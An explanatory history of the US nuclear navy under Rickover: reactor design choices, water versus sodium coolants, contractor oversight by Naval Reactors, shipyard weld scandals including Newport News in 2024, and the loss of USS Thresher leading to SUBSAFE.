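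The rule about familiar materials also had exceptions. Hewlett and Duncan (1974) write in *Nuclear Navy*, an official history, that Rickover's group discovered how little anyone knew about water's effects on the metals in a reactor plant, and had laboratories study them. The core also needed a metal that would resist corrosion without absorbing many neutrons. In 1947 Rickover chose zirconium, which nobody made in quantity. The only American producer of the purest form made about 86 pounds in 1948 and charged between $135 and $235 a pound. By 1950 Rickover was having Westinghouse build a plant at Bettis to make 3,000 pounds a month. He accepted a new material when no familiar one would do, but he insisted on extensive research into its properties.

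Electric Boat built a full-size wood and cardboard model of Nautilus's reactor and machinery compartments. Rickover climbed through it to check that sailors could reach the equipment to repair it. Bettis built a working copy of the reactor's cooling system, with real pumps and valves and a dummy core. The copy was so accurate that some of its parts were used in the Idaho prototype, which was running before the copy was finished.

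Automatic protection could also shut the reactor down needlessly. As engineers first brought the Idaho prototype toward criticality in March 1953, it scrammed several times, usually because the instruments were too sensitive. Over the next two months they cut the number of circuits that could trigger a scram by about three-quarters. A needless scram only wastes time on land, but it can endanger a submerged ship.

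### How water steadies the reactor

Water carries heat away from the core, and its hydrogen slows down the neutrons. Neutrons leave a splitting nucleus at high speed, but slow ones are much more likely to split another nucleus of uranium-235, the form of uranium that fissions readily.

When the captain wants more speed, the crew opens the throttle, the turbines draw more steam, and the steam generators take more heat out of the reactor's water. The water returns to the core cooler and therefore denser. This puts more hydrogen between the fuel elements, so more neutrons slow down and cause fission. Power rises until the reactor makes as much heat as the turbines use. When the crew closes the throttle, the water comes back hotter and less dense, and power falls. The operator can adjust the temperature with the control rods, but does not have to move them to keep the reactor from running away.

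This effect does not remove the heat that fission products give off after a scram. It also makes power jump if a pump suddenly sends cold water into a hot core, so designers have to guard against unexpected cooling as well as overheating.

Water can carry heat out of the core without a pump. Hot water rises, so if the steam generators sit higher than the core, the water can circulate by itself. The Idaho National Laboratory describes a prototype for this system that first went critical in September 1965. Its hull floated in a basin, where operators could rock it as if it were at sea. USS Narwhal was the first submarine with the system, though it still needed its pumps at high speed.

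As the plant cools after a shutdown, the water becomes denser, slows more neutrons and pushes the core back toward criticality. The control rods must therefore absorb enough neutrons to keep even a cold core shut down. Naval Reactors taught its engineers to meet this requirement with one rod stuck all the way out. Designers normally assume that the stuck rod is the one with the greatest effect.

The Army's SL-1 reactor in Idaho did not meet that standard, because withdrawing its central rod alone could make it critical. On January 3, 1961, during maintenance, someone pulled that rod out too far by hand. The burst of power killed all three men on duty.

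### Highly enriched fuel

Natural uranium is only about 0.7 percent uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which seldom fissions in this kind of reactor. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, and most power stations use fuel with 3 to 5 percent. Fuel with 20 percent or more counts as highly enriched, and the US Navy's has over 90 percent.

Such fuel packs many years of energy into a core small enough for a submarine. It also makes the reactor easier to restart soon after a scram. In the hours after a shutdown, xenon, which absorbs neutrons, builds up in the core. If the core has little fuel to spare, the crew may have to wait for the xenon to decay before restarting the reactor, which may take too long for a warship.

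The disadvantage is that a new core contains far more uranium-235 than it needs on its first day. To control the excess, designers add a "burnable poison", a material that absorbs neutrons and is gradually used up as the fuel burns, and control rods absorb the remaining surplus neutrons. Highly enriched fuel also contains little uranium-238, which helps to steady a civilian reactor by absorbing more neutrons as the fuel heats up. A naval reactor therefore depends more for its stability on its water becoming less dense as it heats. Highly enriched uranium can be used in bombs, so some arms-control specialists want the Navy to switch to low-enriched fuel.

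The program improved its cores in steps. According to Hewlett and Duncan, the first core in Nautilus lasted 62,000 miles, the second 90,000 and the third 140,000. The first cost $4 million to build and the third about $3 million.

### The price of a lighter ship

People often pressed Rickover to make new ships smaller and lighter by reducing the radiation shielding. He told the subcommittee that removing 100 tons of shielding from a typical submarine would make the ship only 2 percent lighter but raise the crew's radiation exposure to ten times its current level.

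The people operating the ships received an average radiation dose of about 0.1 rem in 1978, when the federal limit for workers was 5 rem a year. Ten times that average would have been about 1 rem, so most of the crew could probably have stayed within the limit on the lighter ship. Rickover still refused, because he wanted to keep exposure as low as he reasonably could.

Rickover was just as skeptical about lighter reactors. He thought every proposal he had reviewed gave up sound engineering for performance that existed only in theory. In July 1957, after a year's study for the Navy, General Electric and two partners concluded that a gas-cooled reactor could be light enough for a large destroyer. Rickover's group had already rejected gas cooling, and Hewlett and Duncan say it easily refuted the claim that such a reactor would save much weight.

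Critics would later charge that this attitude froze submarine design. But Rickover had earlier been willing to try a more ambitious coolant himself.

### The case for sodium

Liquid metal coolant appealed to submarine designers from the beginning. An early report proposed mounting the reactor outside the hull, along the keel, and cooling it with a mixture of sodium and potassium (U.S. Naval Institute, 1970). According to one account from the American Nuclear Society, Rickover at first leaned toward sodium, partly because engineers knew more about sodium-cooled reactors than about pressurized-water reactors.

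Sodium carries heat very well and stays liquid at high temperatures without high pressure, so a sodium-cooled plant can make hotter steam and run its turbines more efficiently. Defense Media Network notes that the reactor in the sodium-cooled submarine Seawolf was more compact than the one in Nautilus and used superheated steam, which is hotter than the boiling point at its pressure. Sodium also conducts electricity, so an electromagnetic pump can push it through a pipe with no moving parts and no seals to leak. The American Nuclear Society's *Seawolf Tries Sodium* says these pumps needed only a quarter as much power as the pumps in the water-cooled design.

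The drawbacks were also clear early on. The reactor needed more uranium than a water-cooled one of the same power. Sodium is solid at room temperature, so the crew would have to heat the pipes whenever the reactor was off. Sodium also becomes intensely radioactive in the core and reacts violently with water. In a steam generator, only the metal walls of the tubes would separate the sodium from the water.

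The Knolls laboratory had already been working on a sodium-cooled power reactor for the commission. That project ran into budget trouble and became a submarine project in 1950.

### Seawolf and its prototype

General Electric built the prototype at West Milton, New York, inside a steel sphere 225 feet across that could contain the radioactivity from an accident. To guard against leaks, the Knolls engineers gave the steam generator tubes double walls with mercury in between. Mercury in the sodium or steam in the mercury would show that one of the walls had failed.

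The sodium-cooled prototype began operating in the spring of 1955, two years after the water-cooled one in Idaho. In June it ran at full power for the equivalent of a voyage of more than 2,000 miles. A few weeks later a small generator attached to it supplied the first nuclear electricity for commercial distribution.

In July the operators found mercury in the sodium. By the end of the summer each superheater, which gave the steam its extra heat, had also leaked. Knolls did not get both steam circuits running again until January 1956.

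By then Electric Boat had installed the same kind of plant in Seawolf, and the schedule left no time to replace the suspect equipment before the ship's trials. In August 1956, during a full-power run at the dock, its plant leaked too. The sodium-potassium alloy that had replaced the mercury between the tube walls had worsened corrosion that cracked the steam piping in two places. Rickover told Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1957 that people had worked around the clock for three months to find and fix one small leak.

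The engineers bypassed the superheaters and plugged some of the tubes. This cut Seawolf's power by roughly a fifth, but it could still reach about 90 percent of its intended speed. The power a ship needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so the last few knots take the most power.

In November 1956, before Seawolf had gone to sea, Rickover told the Atomic Energy Commission that he was preparing to replace its reactor with a water-cooled one. Hewlett and Duncan quote him as saying that sodium plants were "expensive to build, complex to operate", that small faults could shut them down for a long time, and that repairs were difficult and slow. He told the Joint Committee that sodium might have advantages on land but was "too dangerous for a ship".

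The Navy used the sodium plant for almost two years anyway. Seawolf traveled more than 71,000 miles on it, farther than Nautilus had gone on its first core. The history site NR-HA lists a 60-day submerged run that ended in October 1958. Conversion to a water-cooled plant began late that year. The conversion was practical partly because Seawolf's reactor compartment was much larger than the sodium plant required. The ship returned to service in September 1960.

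The sodium plant worked, though it fell short of its promised performance. The two plants also differed in more than their coolants. Different companies built them, and Westinghouse had almost a year's head start on the water-cooled one. With one prototype and one ship of each kind, it is hard to know how many of the leaks a better steam generator would have prevented. Hewlett and Duncan think the Navy would have had to solve the problem if the water-cooled plant in Nautilus had failed, but its success made the effort unnecessary.

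### The wait before a repair

Better steam generators could not have changed how long sodium stays radioactive. In the core, neutrons turn some of the oxygen in water into nitrogen-16, which has a half-life of about 7 seconds. They turn some sodium into sodium-24, which has a half-life of about 15 hours. Half of the radioactive atoms decay in each half-life, so the fraction left after *n* half-lives is (1/2)ⁿ. It takes 9.97 half-lives to get down to a thousandth:

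- Nitrogen-16: 9.97 × 7.1 seconds = about 71 seconds.
- Sodium-24: 9.97 × 15 hours = about 150 hours, or a little over six days.

| Time after shutdown | Nitrogen-16 left | Sodium-24 left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.3% | 99.9% |
| 1 hour | effectively none | 95% |
| 1 day | effectively none | 33% |
| 3 days | effectively none | 3.6% |
| 6 days | effectively none | 0.13% |

Sodium also becomes much more radioactive than water, by a factor of 30,000 according to what Rickover told the Joint Committee. If that ratio applies at the moment of shutdown, sodium takes about 15 half-lives, or more than nine days, to fall to water's initial level.

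In a water-cooled plant, the radiation from the coolant drops sharply within minutes of shutdown. Cobalt-60 and other radioactive metals remain in the pipes, and the core is still dangerous behind its shield, but sailors who take precautions can enter the reactor compartment to fix a valve while the ship runs on its battery or diesel generator. With sodium, they might have to wait for days. The battery would run out long before then, and a submarine under the Arctic ice could not come up to run its diesel.

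Nobody entered Seawolf's reactor compartment in the roughly two years that the sodium plant operated, according to the American Nuclear Society. That suggests the equipment inside was fairly reliable. It may also mean that the crew put up with faults it would have repaired on Nautilus.

### Liquid metal in the Soviet Navy

The Soviet Navy went further with liquid metal, using a mixture of lead and bismuth that, unlike sodium, does not react violently with water. Its first such submarine, K-27, entered service in 1963 with two reactors.

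On May 24, 1968, impurities in K-27's coolant blocked the flow through part of one reactor core. The fuel overheated and failed, and radioactive gas spread through the submarine. The crew brought it home, but by the usual count nine men died of radiation injuries. The Soviet Navy never returned K-27 to service and in 1982 sank it in shallow water in the Kara Sea, with the fuel still aboard.

Lead-bismuth freezes at about 125 degrees Celsius, so the crew has to keep it hot even in port. Neutrons also turn some of the bismuth into polonium-210, which has a half-life of 138 days and so takes nearly four years to decay to a thousandth of its original amount. Polonium's radiation cannot get through skin, so the main danger is breathing it in or swallowing it after a leak.

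After K-27, the Soviet Navy built seven small submarines that NATO called the Alfa class. They had lead-bismuth reactors, extensive automation and crews of about thirty, and they could exceed 40 knots. The shore equipment meant to keep their coolant warm was unreliable, so crews often left the reactors running in port. The coolant froze in the first ship and ruined its reactor. All but one had left service by about 1990.

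The Soviet Alfa submarines were among the fastest ever built, which contradicts Rickover's claim that the performance of lighter reactors was only theoretical. They also had the maintenance troubles he had warned about. Changing the coolant alone would not have made the Soviet fleet safe, since its submarines with water-cooled reactors had fatal accidents too.

### Rickover's own gambles

Rickover had Electric Boat start building Nautilus before its prototype had run, which looks like the opposite of conservative engineering. In 1948 J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory, expected a test reactor in five years, a shipboard reactor in ten and nuclear combat ships in fifteen. Rickover skipped the usual test reactor, in which engineers spread out the parts so that they can study and change them, and built a prototype that had to fit inside a hull from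 the start.

The Navy's ship designers wanted the prototype to run for four months before they began the submarine's detailed design. On that schedule, they did not expect to finish before September 1956. To meet Rickover's date of January 1955, they would have to give the shipbuilder a contract five months before the prototype started. A Navy board also proposed building the first ship only as a test vehicle, without torpedo tubes. A more senior board restored the tubes after Rickover briefed it.

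Hewlett and Duncan describe Rickover as gambling that no law of nature prevented a small, powerful reactor that sailors could operate. If he had been wrong, the Navy would have wasted a hull and he would have been blamed, but the unfinished submarine would not have exposed anyone to radiation. His principle was to run the prototype before the ship's reactor, and the prototype reached full power about nineteen months before Nautilus went to sea. Developing two coolants at once cost more, but it allowed the program to survive the failure of either.

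The prototype's simulated Atlantic crossing in 1953 is harder to defend in this way. The engineers had planned a 24-hour run, and Rickover ordered 100 hours over some objections. After about 60 hours the machinery began to malfunction, but Rickover, who was in Washington, refused every request to stop. Hewlett and Duncan say the trouble was in the steam plant and other machinery, and that the reactor was in no danger. The Idaho National Laboratory gives a more worrying account. A condenser tube leaked, someone detected radiation nearby, and then a steam generator developed small leaks. The crew halved the power for part of the run. A condenser belongs to the steam circuit, so the radiation may have meant that the barrier between that circuit and the reactor's water circuit had failed, a risk Rickover was willing to take at a remote desert site.

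Seawolf is the most awkward case for Rickover. He had the ship and its prototype built at nearly the same time, so the leaks in the prototype at West Milton came too late to change the ship's steam generators. After telling Congress that sodium was too dangerous for a ship, he let a crew serve on Seawolf with its sodium-cooled reactor until late 1958. He had already decided to replace the plant, and the conservative choice would have been to keep Seawolf in port until the new one was ready, though he may have judged the risk acceptable for one ship for a limited time.

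## Government engineers inside laboratories, factories and shipyards

Rickover's design rules depended on sound parts, nearly all of which were made by private companies. He first assumed he could rely on industry's existing standards. Duncan writes that Rickover soon found companies treating those standards as goals and the written procedures as useful guides. The wrong pipe in Nautilus was one result. Rickover concluded that his own engineers had to understand the contractors' work well enough to judge it, and that some had to work beside the contractors every day.

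### Technical direction

Krahn calls this approach "technical direction" and contrasts it with the "management oversight" that the rest of the Energy Department practices. Suppose a laboratory reports that a weld in a steam generator tends to crack and proposes a different alloy. Under management oversight, officials check that the laboratory followed its review process and that the change fits the budget and schedule. Under technical direction, a government engineer who knows welding also studies the test results and decides whether the fleet gets the new alloy. He may notice, for example, that the laboratory tested its samples in cleaner water than a ship would use.

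He can do this only if he is about as good as the laboratory's own engineers. Krahn writes that without such people, headquarters would depend too much on its contractors' proposals and would struggle to see where a contractor was weak or to force an improvement. An official with the power to decide but without the knowledge may be worse than one who only checks the paperwork, because he can overrule people who know better.

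According to Yang's *How Hyman Rickover Built the Nuclear Navy*, the Atomic Energy Commission first ran the contracts for the first cores' zirconium through another of its divisions, whose manufacturers were slow to produce good metal. After about a year, Rickover got permission to have Westinghouse make it at Bettis. He invited other companies to bid only once the process worked, so by then his engineers knew what good zirconium was and how to make it.

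### Who does what

In 1980 Rickover's Washington office had 359 people, including clerks. Duncan divides its staff into three main groups. Technical engineers were each responsible for a type of equipment or a subject, such as valves or reactor materials. Project officers coordinated this work for a class of ship. A business section handled contracts and budgets. If a valve broke, Rickover could therefore get advice from different people on the cause, the ship's schedule and the terms of the contract.

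Yang describes a case of reactor valve corrosion in which Rickover held four people responsible: the officer in charge of valves, the safety engineer, the submarine's project officer and the project officer at the site. This seems to conflict with Rickover's own maxim that shared responsibility means nobody is responsible. The overlap made problems harder to miss, and it worked because Rickover himself settled the arguments.

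Headquarters approves the detailed specifications, and the laboratories, manufacturers and shipyards do most of the work. General Electric ran the Knolls laboratory until 1993, and Westinghouse ran the Bettis laboratory until the late 1990s. Fluor Marine Propulsion has run both since 2018. The government owns the laboratories, and most of their employees stay when the operator changes, so the program can replace the company without losing the people who know the reactors. It cannot do this at the Electric Boat and Newport News shipyards, because private companies own them.

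### The field representative

Rickover had seventeen field offices in 1980. The Pittsburgh office, which monitored Bettis, had 68 people, and the Schenectady office, which monitored Knolls, had 61. Most of the others were much smaller; at the Norfolk Naval Shipyard, the representative had five assistants.

According to Krahn, a candidate for field representative needed an outstanding record in his specialty and an interest in the rest of the program. He spent time with all the important divisions at headquarters and then one to two years as an assistant in a field office. There he studied the site, took courses and passed regular written and oral examinations. Headquarters considered him to run a field office only if the representative he had worked for endorsed him.

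The representative and his assistants inspected fabrication in the shops and the reactor plants aboard ships at the pier, and monitored radiation safety and quality control. They looked for small signs of larger trouble, such as workers who lacked the right qualifications. The representative, whose job Rickover said required "God-like qualities", had to tell the contractor what was wrong and make sure it acted. Rickover forbade him to say how to fix the problem, because he would then be doing the contractor's job and relieving it of responsibility.

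The power of Rickover's representatives to intervene was clearest at Shippingport, a civilian power station in Pennsylvania that his program developed and the Duquesne Light Company operated. A representative was always on watch in the control room and could have the reactor shut down. This happened twice in about 25 years, both times in 1958. On March 15 the representative thought the company was cooling the reactor too quickly, and on June 10 the representative had it shut down until the company corrected faults in the nuclear instruments. At shipyards, representatives relied more on persuasion and on the yard's knowledge that they would be calling Rickover.

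Rickover's representative at each site had to call in on set days every week, even if he had nothing to report. He also sent a weekly letter, with his assistants' reports attached. He saw those reports only after the assistants had signed them, and he could not change their wording. He could cross out a paragraph he thought too minor, but Rickover still had to be able to read it. An empty report made Rickover suspect that the writer had not been looking.

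A representative who stayed too long could start to see the yard's problems as its managers did, because he heard their reasons for delays every day and many of those reasons were good. Rickover therefore banned social contact with contractors. Yang quotes his warning to one project officer: "You're not even to let your dogs get friendly with their dogs". Field postings were also temporary, and a successful representative could expect a senior job at headquarters, where he would know from experience what a shipyard could do. Rickover otherwise believed that people should expect to keep their jobs indefinitely, but he evidently valued a representative's independence more than his familiarity with one yard.

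### A pump's path into a ship

Duncan and Krahn describe the controls on parts and shipyard work in general. For a pump that drives water through the reactor, the main stages would be roughly these:

1. Laboratory engineers draft a specification covering the pump's materials, welds and tests. The responsible engineer at headquarters approves it. In headquarters documents "should" is as binding as "shall", because Rickover refused to let "should" mean that a step was optional.
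2. The program's purchasing contractor orders the pump. The manufacturer records where the metal came from and how each test went, and government representatives check its work.
3. The shipyard receives the pump and confirms that it matches the order.
4. A yard engineer signs a work order, which releases the drawings, manuals and tools. A qualified welder joins the pump to its pipes. Radiographers then photograph the inside of the weld with penetrating radiation, and reviewers look for flaws. The label on the film identifies the joint and the ship.
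5. Workers and inspectors sign for the completed steps. On some forms, the signature certifies that the person saw the work and that it was correct.
6. Test engineers run the pump with the rest of its system, while laboratory staff monitor the tests. Someone may already have signed for its installation, since the pump cannot run properly until the surrounding system is ready.

These records let an investigator trace a bad weld back through the work that produced it. Rickover's engineers also used them before anything failed, to do what they called a vertical audit. They picked a fairly complicated job and traced it from the first work order to the last signature, including how the yard had bought the material.

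Vertical audits were part of a week-long visit by about a dozen people. The yard had a month or two of warning. The team could include Rickover's representatives from that yard or another, and experts from the laboratories, but never the yard's own employees. In the audit Duncan describes, a specialist spent hours looking at weld films and found only one misfiled. Others found that the yard was slow to respond to a radiation drill, that its examination for crane operators reused old questions, and that many of its best engineers were in offices when they were needed on the waterfront. The team also worried that the supply officers who checked incoming material often didn't know enough to judge its quality.

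Two auditors watched the yard examine a young man for a job in radiation control. The examiners asked him what he would do if a hose broke and spilled slightly radioactive water in a dry dock. Rickover later asked how the auditors could be sure the yard had not put forward its best candidates.

Rickover flew in at the end of the week to question the yard's managers himself. Even so, he sometimes doubted that the audits did much good, because a yard could lose its gains as soon as a less competent manager took over.

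### Buying from the only seller

The program awarded most of its contracts without competition, after what Krahn calls "tough negotiation", and its relationships with contractors lasted for decades. Contractors seldom made major personnel changes without discussing them with headquarters first, and headquarters warned them early about cuts in work. This stability allowed companies to train specialists whom nobody else would employ.

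When a buyer cannot go to another supplier, it helps in bargaining if the buyer's engineers know how long a job should take and what the materials cost. Rickover required his technical sections to handle their own cost estimates and contract terms, and to consider how each technical decision would affect the contract.

Rickover's strict standards also reduced the number of willing suppliers. For Shippingport's last core, no company would offer a fixed price for the metal grids that held the fuel rods apart, so Bettis made them itself. Each grid needed more than 2,000 precise measurements. The laboratory hired several hundred people, many just out of high school, to assemble the core.

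The shipyards were harder to replace. When the commander of the Navy's Portsmouth yard declined to build the first nuclear submarine in 1950, Rickover called Electric Boat from the commander's telephone and offered it the work. Seven American yards built nuclear vessels, but by the mid-1970s only Electric Boat and Newport News still did. Newport News is the only yard equipped to build the current class of carrier, according to WVTF's *Hegseth rails against cost overruns while touring Newport News Shipbuilding* (2026). The two yards delivered two submarines in 2025, but the Navy will need 2.3 a year to meet its commitments under AUKUS, the submarine agreement with Australia and Britain.

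The companies are spreading the work over more sites. Huntington Ingalls Industries (HII), which owns Newport News, reported in its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) that it doubled its outsourcing in 2025 and expects a further 30 percent increase in 2026. This may relieve the shortage of workers, but it also gives government inspectors more places to watch.

### The claims of the 1970s

A shipbuilding contract sets a price for a particular design. If the Navy changes the design or delivers its drawings late, the builder can claim the extra cost. By the late 1970s, builders had filed about $2.7 billion in such claims, most of it from Litton's Ingalls yard, Newport News and Electric Boat.

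Electric Boat's $544 million claim concerned 18 Los Angeles-class attack submarines. The company had taken the contracts in the early 1970s, before inflation surged. It blamed its losses largely on late and constantly changing drawings from Newport News, which had designed the class. Rickover blamed low bids and bad management, and thought the company was trying to make taxpayers cover the resulting losses. In March 1978 Electric Boat threatened to stop work on the submarines.

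The Navy settled that June. By then the expected overrun on the 18 submarines was $843 million. The Navy accepted that it owed $125 million on the merits of the claim and split the remaining $718 million equally with Electric Boat's parent, General Dynamics:

- The Navy paid $125 million + $359 million = $484 million.
- General Dynamics absorbed $359 million.

The Navy paid its half of the remainder under a law that lets the government amend a contract to aid national defense, even when it owes the contractor nothing. Litton received about $447 million under a similar settlement, and Newport News later settled for about $165 million.

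Rickover had no authority to settle these claims because his office controlled the reactor plants, while other parts of the Navy held the ship contracts. But he had his business section examine them, document those it considered false and refer apparent fraud to investigators. Duncan says Rickover also played a major part in getting Congress to require contractors to certify their claims. The Justice Department twice investigated Electric Boat's claim and brought no charges.

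The settlement shows that technical knowledge gave the Navy little bargaining power when it needed the shipyard to stay open. The Navy's analysts had valued the claim at less than a quarter of what the company asked, but the Navy paid almost four times their figure. General Dynamics also took a heavy loss. Electric Boat's managers complained that Rickover's staff interfered in the running of the yard.

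### Bad welds and wrong steel at Electric Boat

In 1979 and 1980, inspections at Electric Boat found missing and defective welds in submarines under construction, along with steel of the wrong grade. Some records showed that inspectors had accepted welds that were bad or did not exist. Workers had to open up nearly finished ships to check and repair them. The Navy commissioned no submarines from the yard between Indianapolis in January 1980 and Bremerton in March 1981.

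The faults that became public were mainly in the ships' structure, outside the reactor plant. The Navy's ordinary shipbuilding supervisors oversaw that work, and SUBSAFE also covered the parts that keep the sea out. The company's inspectors and the Navy's supervising office took part in the reinspections, and it is not clear that Rickover's representatives found any of the faults first. Those representatives worked in the same yard and had years of experience with its management, but the case suggests that they could know little about work outside the reactor plant.

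Electric Boat then tried to recover some of the repair costs from the Navy, which insured the submarines itself. Rickover was furious that a builder might collect insurance on its own bad work. The company dropped the claim in 1981, after the Navy withheld new submarine orders.

### The Newport News welds of 2024

In September 2024 Newport News disclosed that some of its welders had not followed procedure. Navy Secretary Carlos Del Toro told Congress that the problem affected 26 ships (Military.com, *Navy Says 26 Ships Affected by Faulty Welds at Newport News Shipyard*, 2024). Three were in service: the carrier George Washington and the submarines New Jersey and Hyman G. Rickover. The other 23 were under construction, in maintenance or being refueled. Electric Boat had delivered the Rickover, but each yard builds about half of every Virginia-class submarine, so faulty welds from one yard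 can be in submarines the other delivers.

The yard's own workers revealed the problem by reporting themselves or calling a company hotline. An early Navy memo suggested that some of the faulty work was intentional. A company spokesman quoted in Fabey's *HII acknowledges welding shortcuts on carriers and submarines as lawmakers investigate* said that welders "knowingly circumvented" procedures but that there was no sign of malicious intent.

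The company later told investors that fewer than two dozen welders were involved, according to the defense publisher Janes. Janes also reported that the welders had skipped or shortened the heating of the metal before welding. Preheating slows a weld's cooling and lets hydrogen escape, which makes cracks less likely. The yard and the Navy then developed a way to test the welds and work out how many needed repair.

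Neither the company nor the Navy said exactly where the welds were. Naval Sea Systems Command, the Navy's technical authority for ships, judged that they were not on parts that affected safety or operations, according to Air Force Times' *Navy identifies three vessels impacted by faulty shipyard weld work* (2024). They were therefore probably not in the reactor plant. HII and the Navy referred the matter to the Justice Department, which does not appear to have announced a result. HII's *Commitments and Contingencies* note for 2025, filed in February 2026, lists no liability for the welds, but this is weak evidence that the matter is closed.

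Welds had caused trouble at the yard before. In about 2007, when Northrop Grumman owned the yard, weld problems in the submarine New Hampshire led to a wider investigation of non-nuclear piping. Fein reports that the Navy tied up the first three Virginia-class submarines and extended the inquiry to other submarines and carriers.

Del Toro discussed the 2024 case with HII's chairman, Kirkland Donald, a retired admiral who directed Naval Reactors from 2004 to 2012. A former director understands what the Navy expects, but Naval Reactors has to judge HII's work without deferring to him.

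### Does watching a contractor make it careless?

Rickover told his representatives to point out faults without prescribing the remedy, because a contractor under constant inspection may come to think that quality is the inspector's job. In private yards, a company could also treat a suggestion as a change to the contract and use it to support a claim for more money, so his auditors worded their recommendations carefully.

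The rule is hard to follow in practice. If a representative rejects three proposed repairs and accepts the fourth, he has more or less chosen the repair. Headquarters also approved specifications and procedures in great detail. A yard could fairly blame headquarters if it followed an approved procedure exactly and the procedure was wrong, but not if its welder ignored the procedure.

The known welding faults were mostly in areas that Naval Reactors did not control, so they do not suggest that close oversight made the yards careless. But the yards may have put their best people on the reactor work and left the rest of the ship with weaker crews. The public also hears less about faults in reactor plants, because much of the detail is classified. Comparing bad weld rates for nuclear and non-nuclear work at the same yard would be more informative, but the Navy does not appear to publish those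 figures.

The 2024 case shows why the yard's own sense of responsibility matters. A weld made without enough preheating can look normal and may crack only later, so an inspector who sees the finished joint may not be able to tell that the welder skipped the step. The program cannot station an engineer beside every welder, so it depends on the welder to do the work properly and on his colleagues to speak up if he doesn't. At Newport News some colleagues did speak up, but only after the welds had gone into ships.

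## The loss of USS Thresher and the SUBSAFE program

Naval Reactors is responsible for the reactor plant, but a submarine with a sound reactor can still sink if it floods and the crew cannot surface it. On April 10, 1963, the nuclear attack submarine Thresher sank during a test dive about 220 miles east of Cape Cod, killing all 112 Navy personnel and 17 civilians aboard, 129 people in total.

The Navy responded with SUBSAFE, a certification program for keeping submarines watertight and able to recover from flooding. SUBSAFE belongs to the Naval Sea Systems Command, not Naval Reactors, and it does not cover reactors. Rickover never ran it, although his decisions about Thresher's reactor plant came up in the investigation.

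### Deeper dives and doubtful joints

Portsmouth Naval Shipyard built Thresher, the first submarine of its class, and the Navy commissioned it in August 1961. Published accounts put its test depth, the greatest depth at which it could operate, at 1,300 feet, while earlier submarines had gone to 700. James Bryant, a retired Navy captain who has studied the loss with a team of volunteers, argues in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute that this near doubling was the underlying cause, because designers, shipyards and crews did not adjust to it fast enough.

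Water enters a hole faster at greater depth. The Navy's court of inquiry calculated that a two-inch hole would let in 6 tons of water a minute at 400 feet and 7.9 tons at 700 feet, according to the U.S. Navy's *USS Thresher Interim Release 8*. At 700 feet, the drain pump could remove only 1.1 tons a minute. The flow is proportional to the square root of the depth and the square of the hole's diameter, so at 1,300 feet a two-inch hole would let in about 10.8 tons a minute (7.9 × √(1,300/700)) and a five-inch hole about 67 tons.

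Thresher's seawater pipes and other critical systems had more than 3,000 silver-brazed joints at least two inches across. To braze a joint, a worker melts a silver alloy into the gap between a pipe and its fitting. If the alloy does not spread through the whole gap, the joint can pass a pressure test and still fail later. In November 1960 a five-inch joint failed aboard the submarine Barbel at a depth of about 650 feet. Rickover was worried enough to have brazed joints replaced with welded ones in Thresher's reactor plant and in pipes that ran through the reactor compartment, but the rest of the ship kept its brazed joints.

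In 1962 shipyards got an ultrasonic test that could show how much of a pipe joint had bonded. That August the Bureau of Ships told Portsmouth Naval Shipyard to keep at least one test team working on Thresher throughout its stay in the yard. By November 29 the team had tested 145 old joints and rejected 13.8 percent of them. Workers would have had to strip insulation from the pipes to reach more joints, and on December 4 the yard decided against it. The U.S. Navy court found that the yard told Thresher's captain about this decision but not the Bureau of Ships.

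Results from other submarines were worse. Portsmouth had rejected 22.5 percent of 322 joints on Skipjack and had not reported that to the bureau either. The Mare Island yard had rejected 22.2 percent of 387 joints on Sculpin.

In *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), the admiral then responsible for SUBSAFE's technical requirements extrapolates from the 145 tests to more than 400 substandard joints on Thresher. His estimate assumes that the tested joints were typical, although the yard had started with the easiest to reach. A substandard joint was not necessarily about to fail. The standard required a bond over at least 40 percent of the joint, and Thresher had already made about 40 dives to test depth. Several senior officers thought any joint that had survived those dives must be sound, but joints on other submarines had failed after passing pressure tests, and every deep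 dive strains the metal again.

Thresher spent almost nine months in the yard instead of the planned six. The Navy replaced its captain and executive officer in January 1963, and neither new officer had served on a deep-diving submarine of this kind. In one drill at the pier, the crew took twenty minutes to isolate a simulated leak in a system that the yard had altered.

### The last dive

Thresher began its deep dive at 7:47 in the morning. The rescue ship Skylark waited on the surface and could talk to it only by underwater telephone. The Navy's network of seabed listening stations, known as SOSUS, also picked up sounds from the submarine. The court pieced together this sequence:

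- **9:09.8 to 9:11.3:** SOSUS recorded a noise that may have been air blowing into the ballast tanks.
- **9:11:** The reactor's main coolant pumps, which had been running at fast speed, stopped.
- **About 9:13:** Thresher told Skylark: "Experiencing minor difficulties. Have positive up angle. Am attempting to blow."
- **9:13.5 to 9:14:** SOSUS recorded what may have been a second attempt to blow the tanks.
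- **About 9:16 and 9:17:** Skylark heard two garbled messages. One seemed to include the words "test depth" and the other "nine hundred north".
- **9:18.1:** SOSUS recorded a powerful low-frequency noise, probably the hull collapsing.

The court thought a pipe had probably failed in the engine room, leaving a hole two to five inches across. Seawater then sprayed onto electrical equipment and shorted it out. The reactor scrammed, and the submarine lost the power to drive itself upward.

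The crew's other way to surface was to blow the ballast tanks, forcing compressed air into them to push out the water and make the submarine lighter. Thresher carried about as much compressed air as the previous class, but at greater depth the same amount of air pushes out less water. Three of the four air banks also shut automatically if their control panel lost electrical power, and the crew then had to wait 10 to 50 seconds for air from the fourth.

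Ice probably made this worse. Air cools as it expands through a narrow opening, and the system had no dryers to remove moisture that could freeze. The court had Thresher's sister ship Tinosa blow its tanks at the pier for longer than the few seconds of a normal test. Within about thirty seconds, ice had blocked and ruptured the strainers that kept dirt out of the air valves.

### Did a pipe fail first?

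Bruce Rule, the Navy analyst who studied the SOSUS recordings in 1963 and testified to the court, thinks there was no flooding before the hull collapsed. He made this case fifty years later in a letter, NavSource's *Information and Security Issues Associated with the Loss of the USS THRESHER*. According to Rule, the frequency of the submarine's main electrical supply became unstable at 9:09. Two minutes later that supply failed, which stopped the coolant pumps and scrammed the reactor. The submarine then sank to about 2,400 feet, where the hull collapsed in a tenth of a second.

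Rule's main evidence against a burst pipe is the lack of noise. The court had workers direct a jet of water at test-depth pressure against electronic equipment in a dry dock, and the jet produced tremendous spray, fog and noise. Rule argues that SOSUS would have detected such a jet inside the hull, and that nobody beside one would have calmly reported "minor difficulties" by telephone. He also points to the wreck, which lies in six main pieces, and argues that a hull that had gradually filled with water would not have burst apart so violently.

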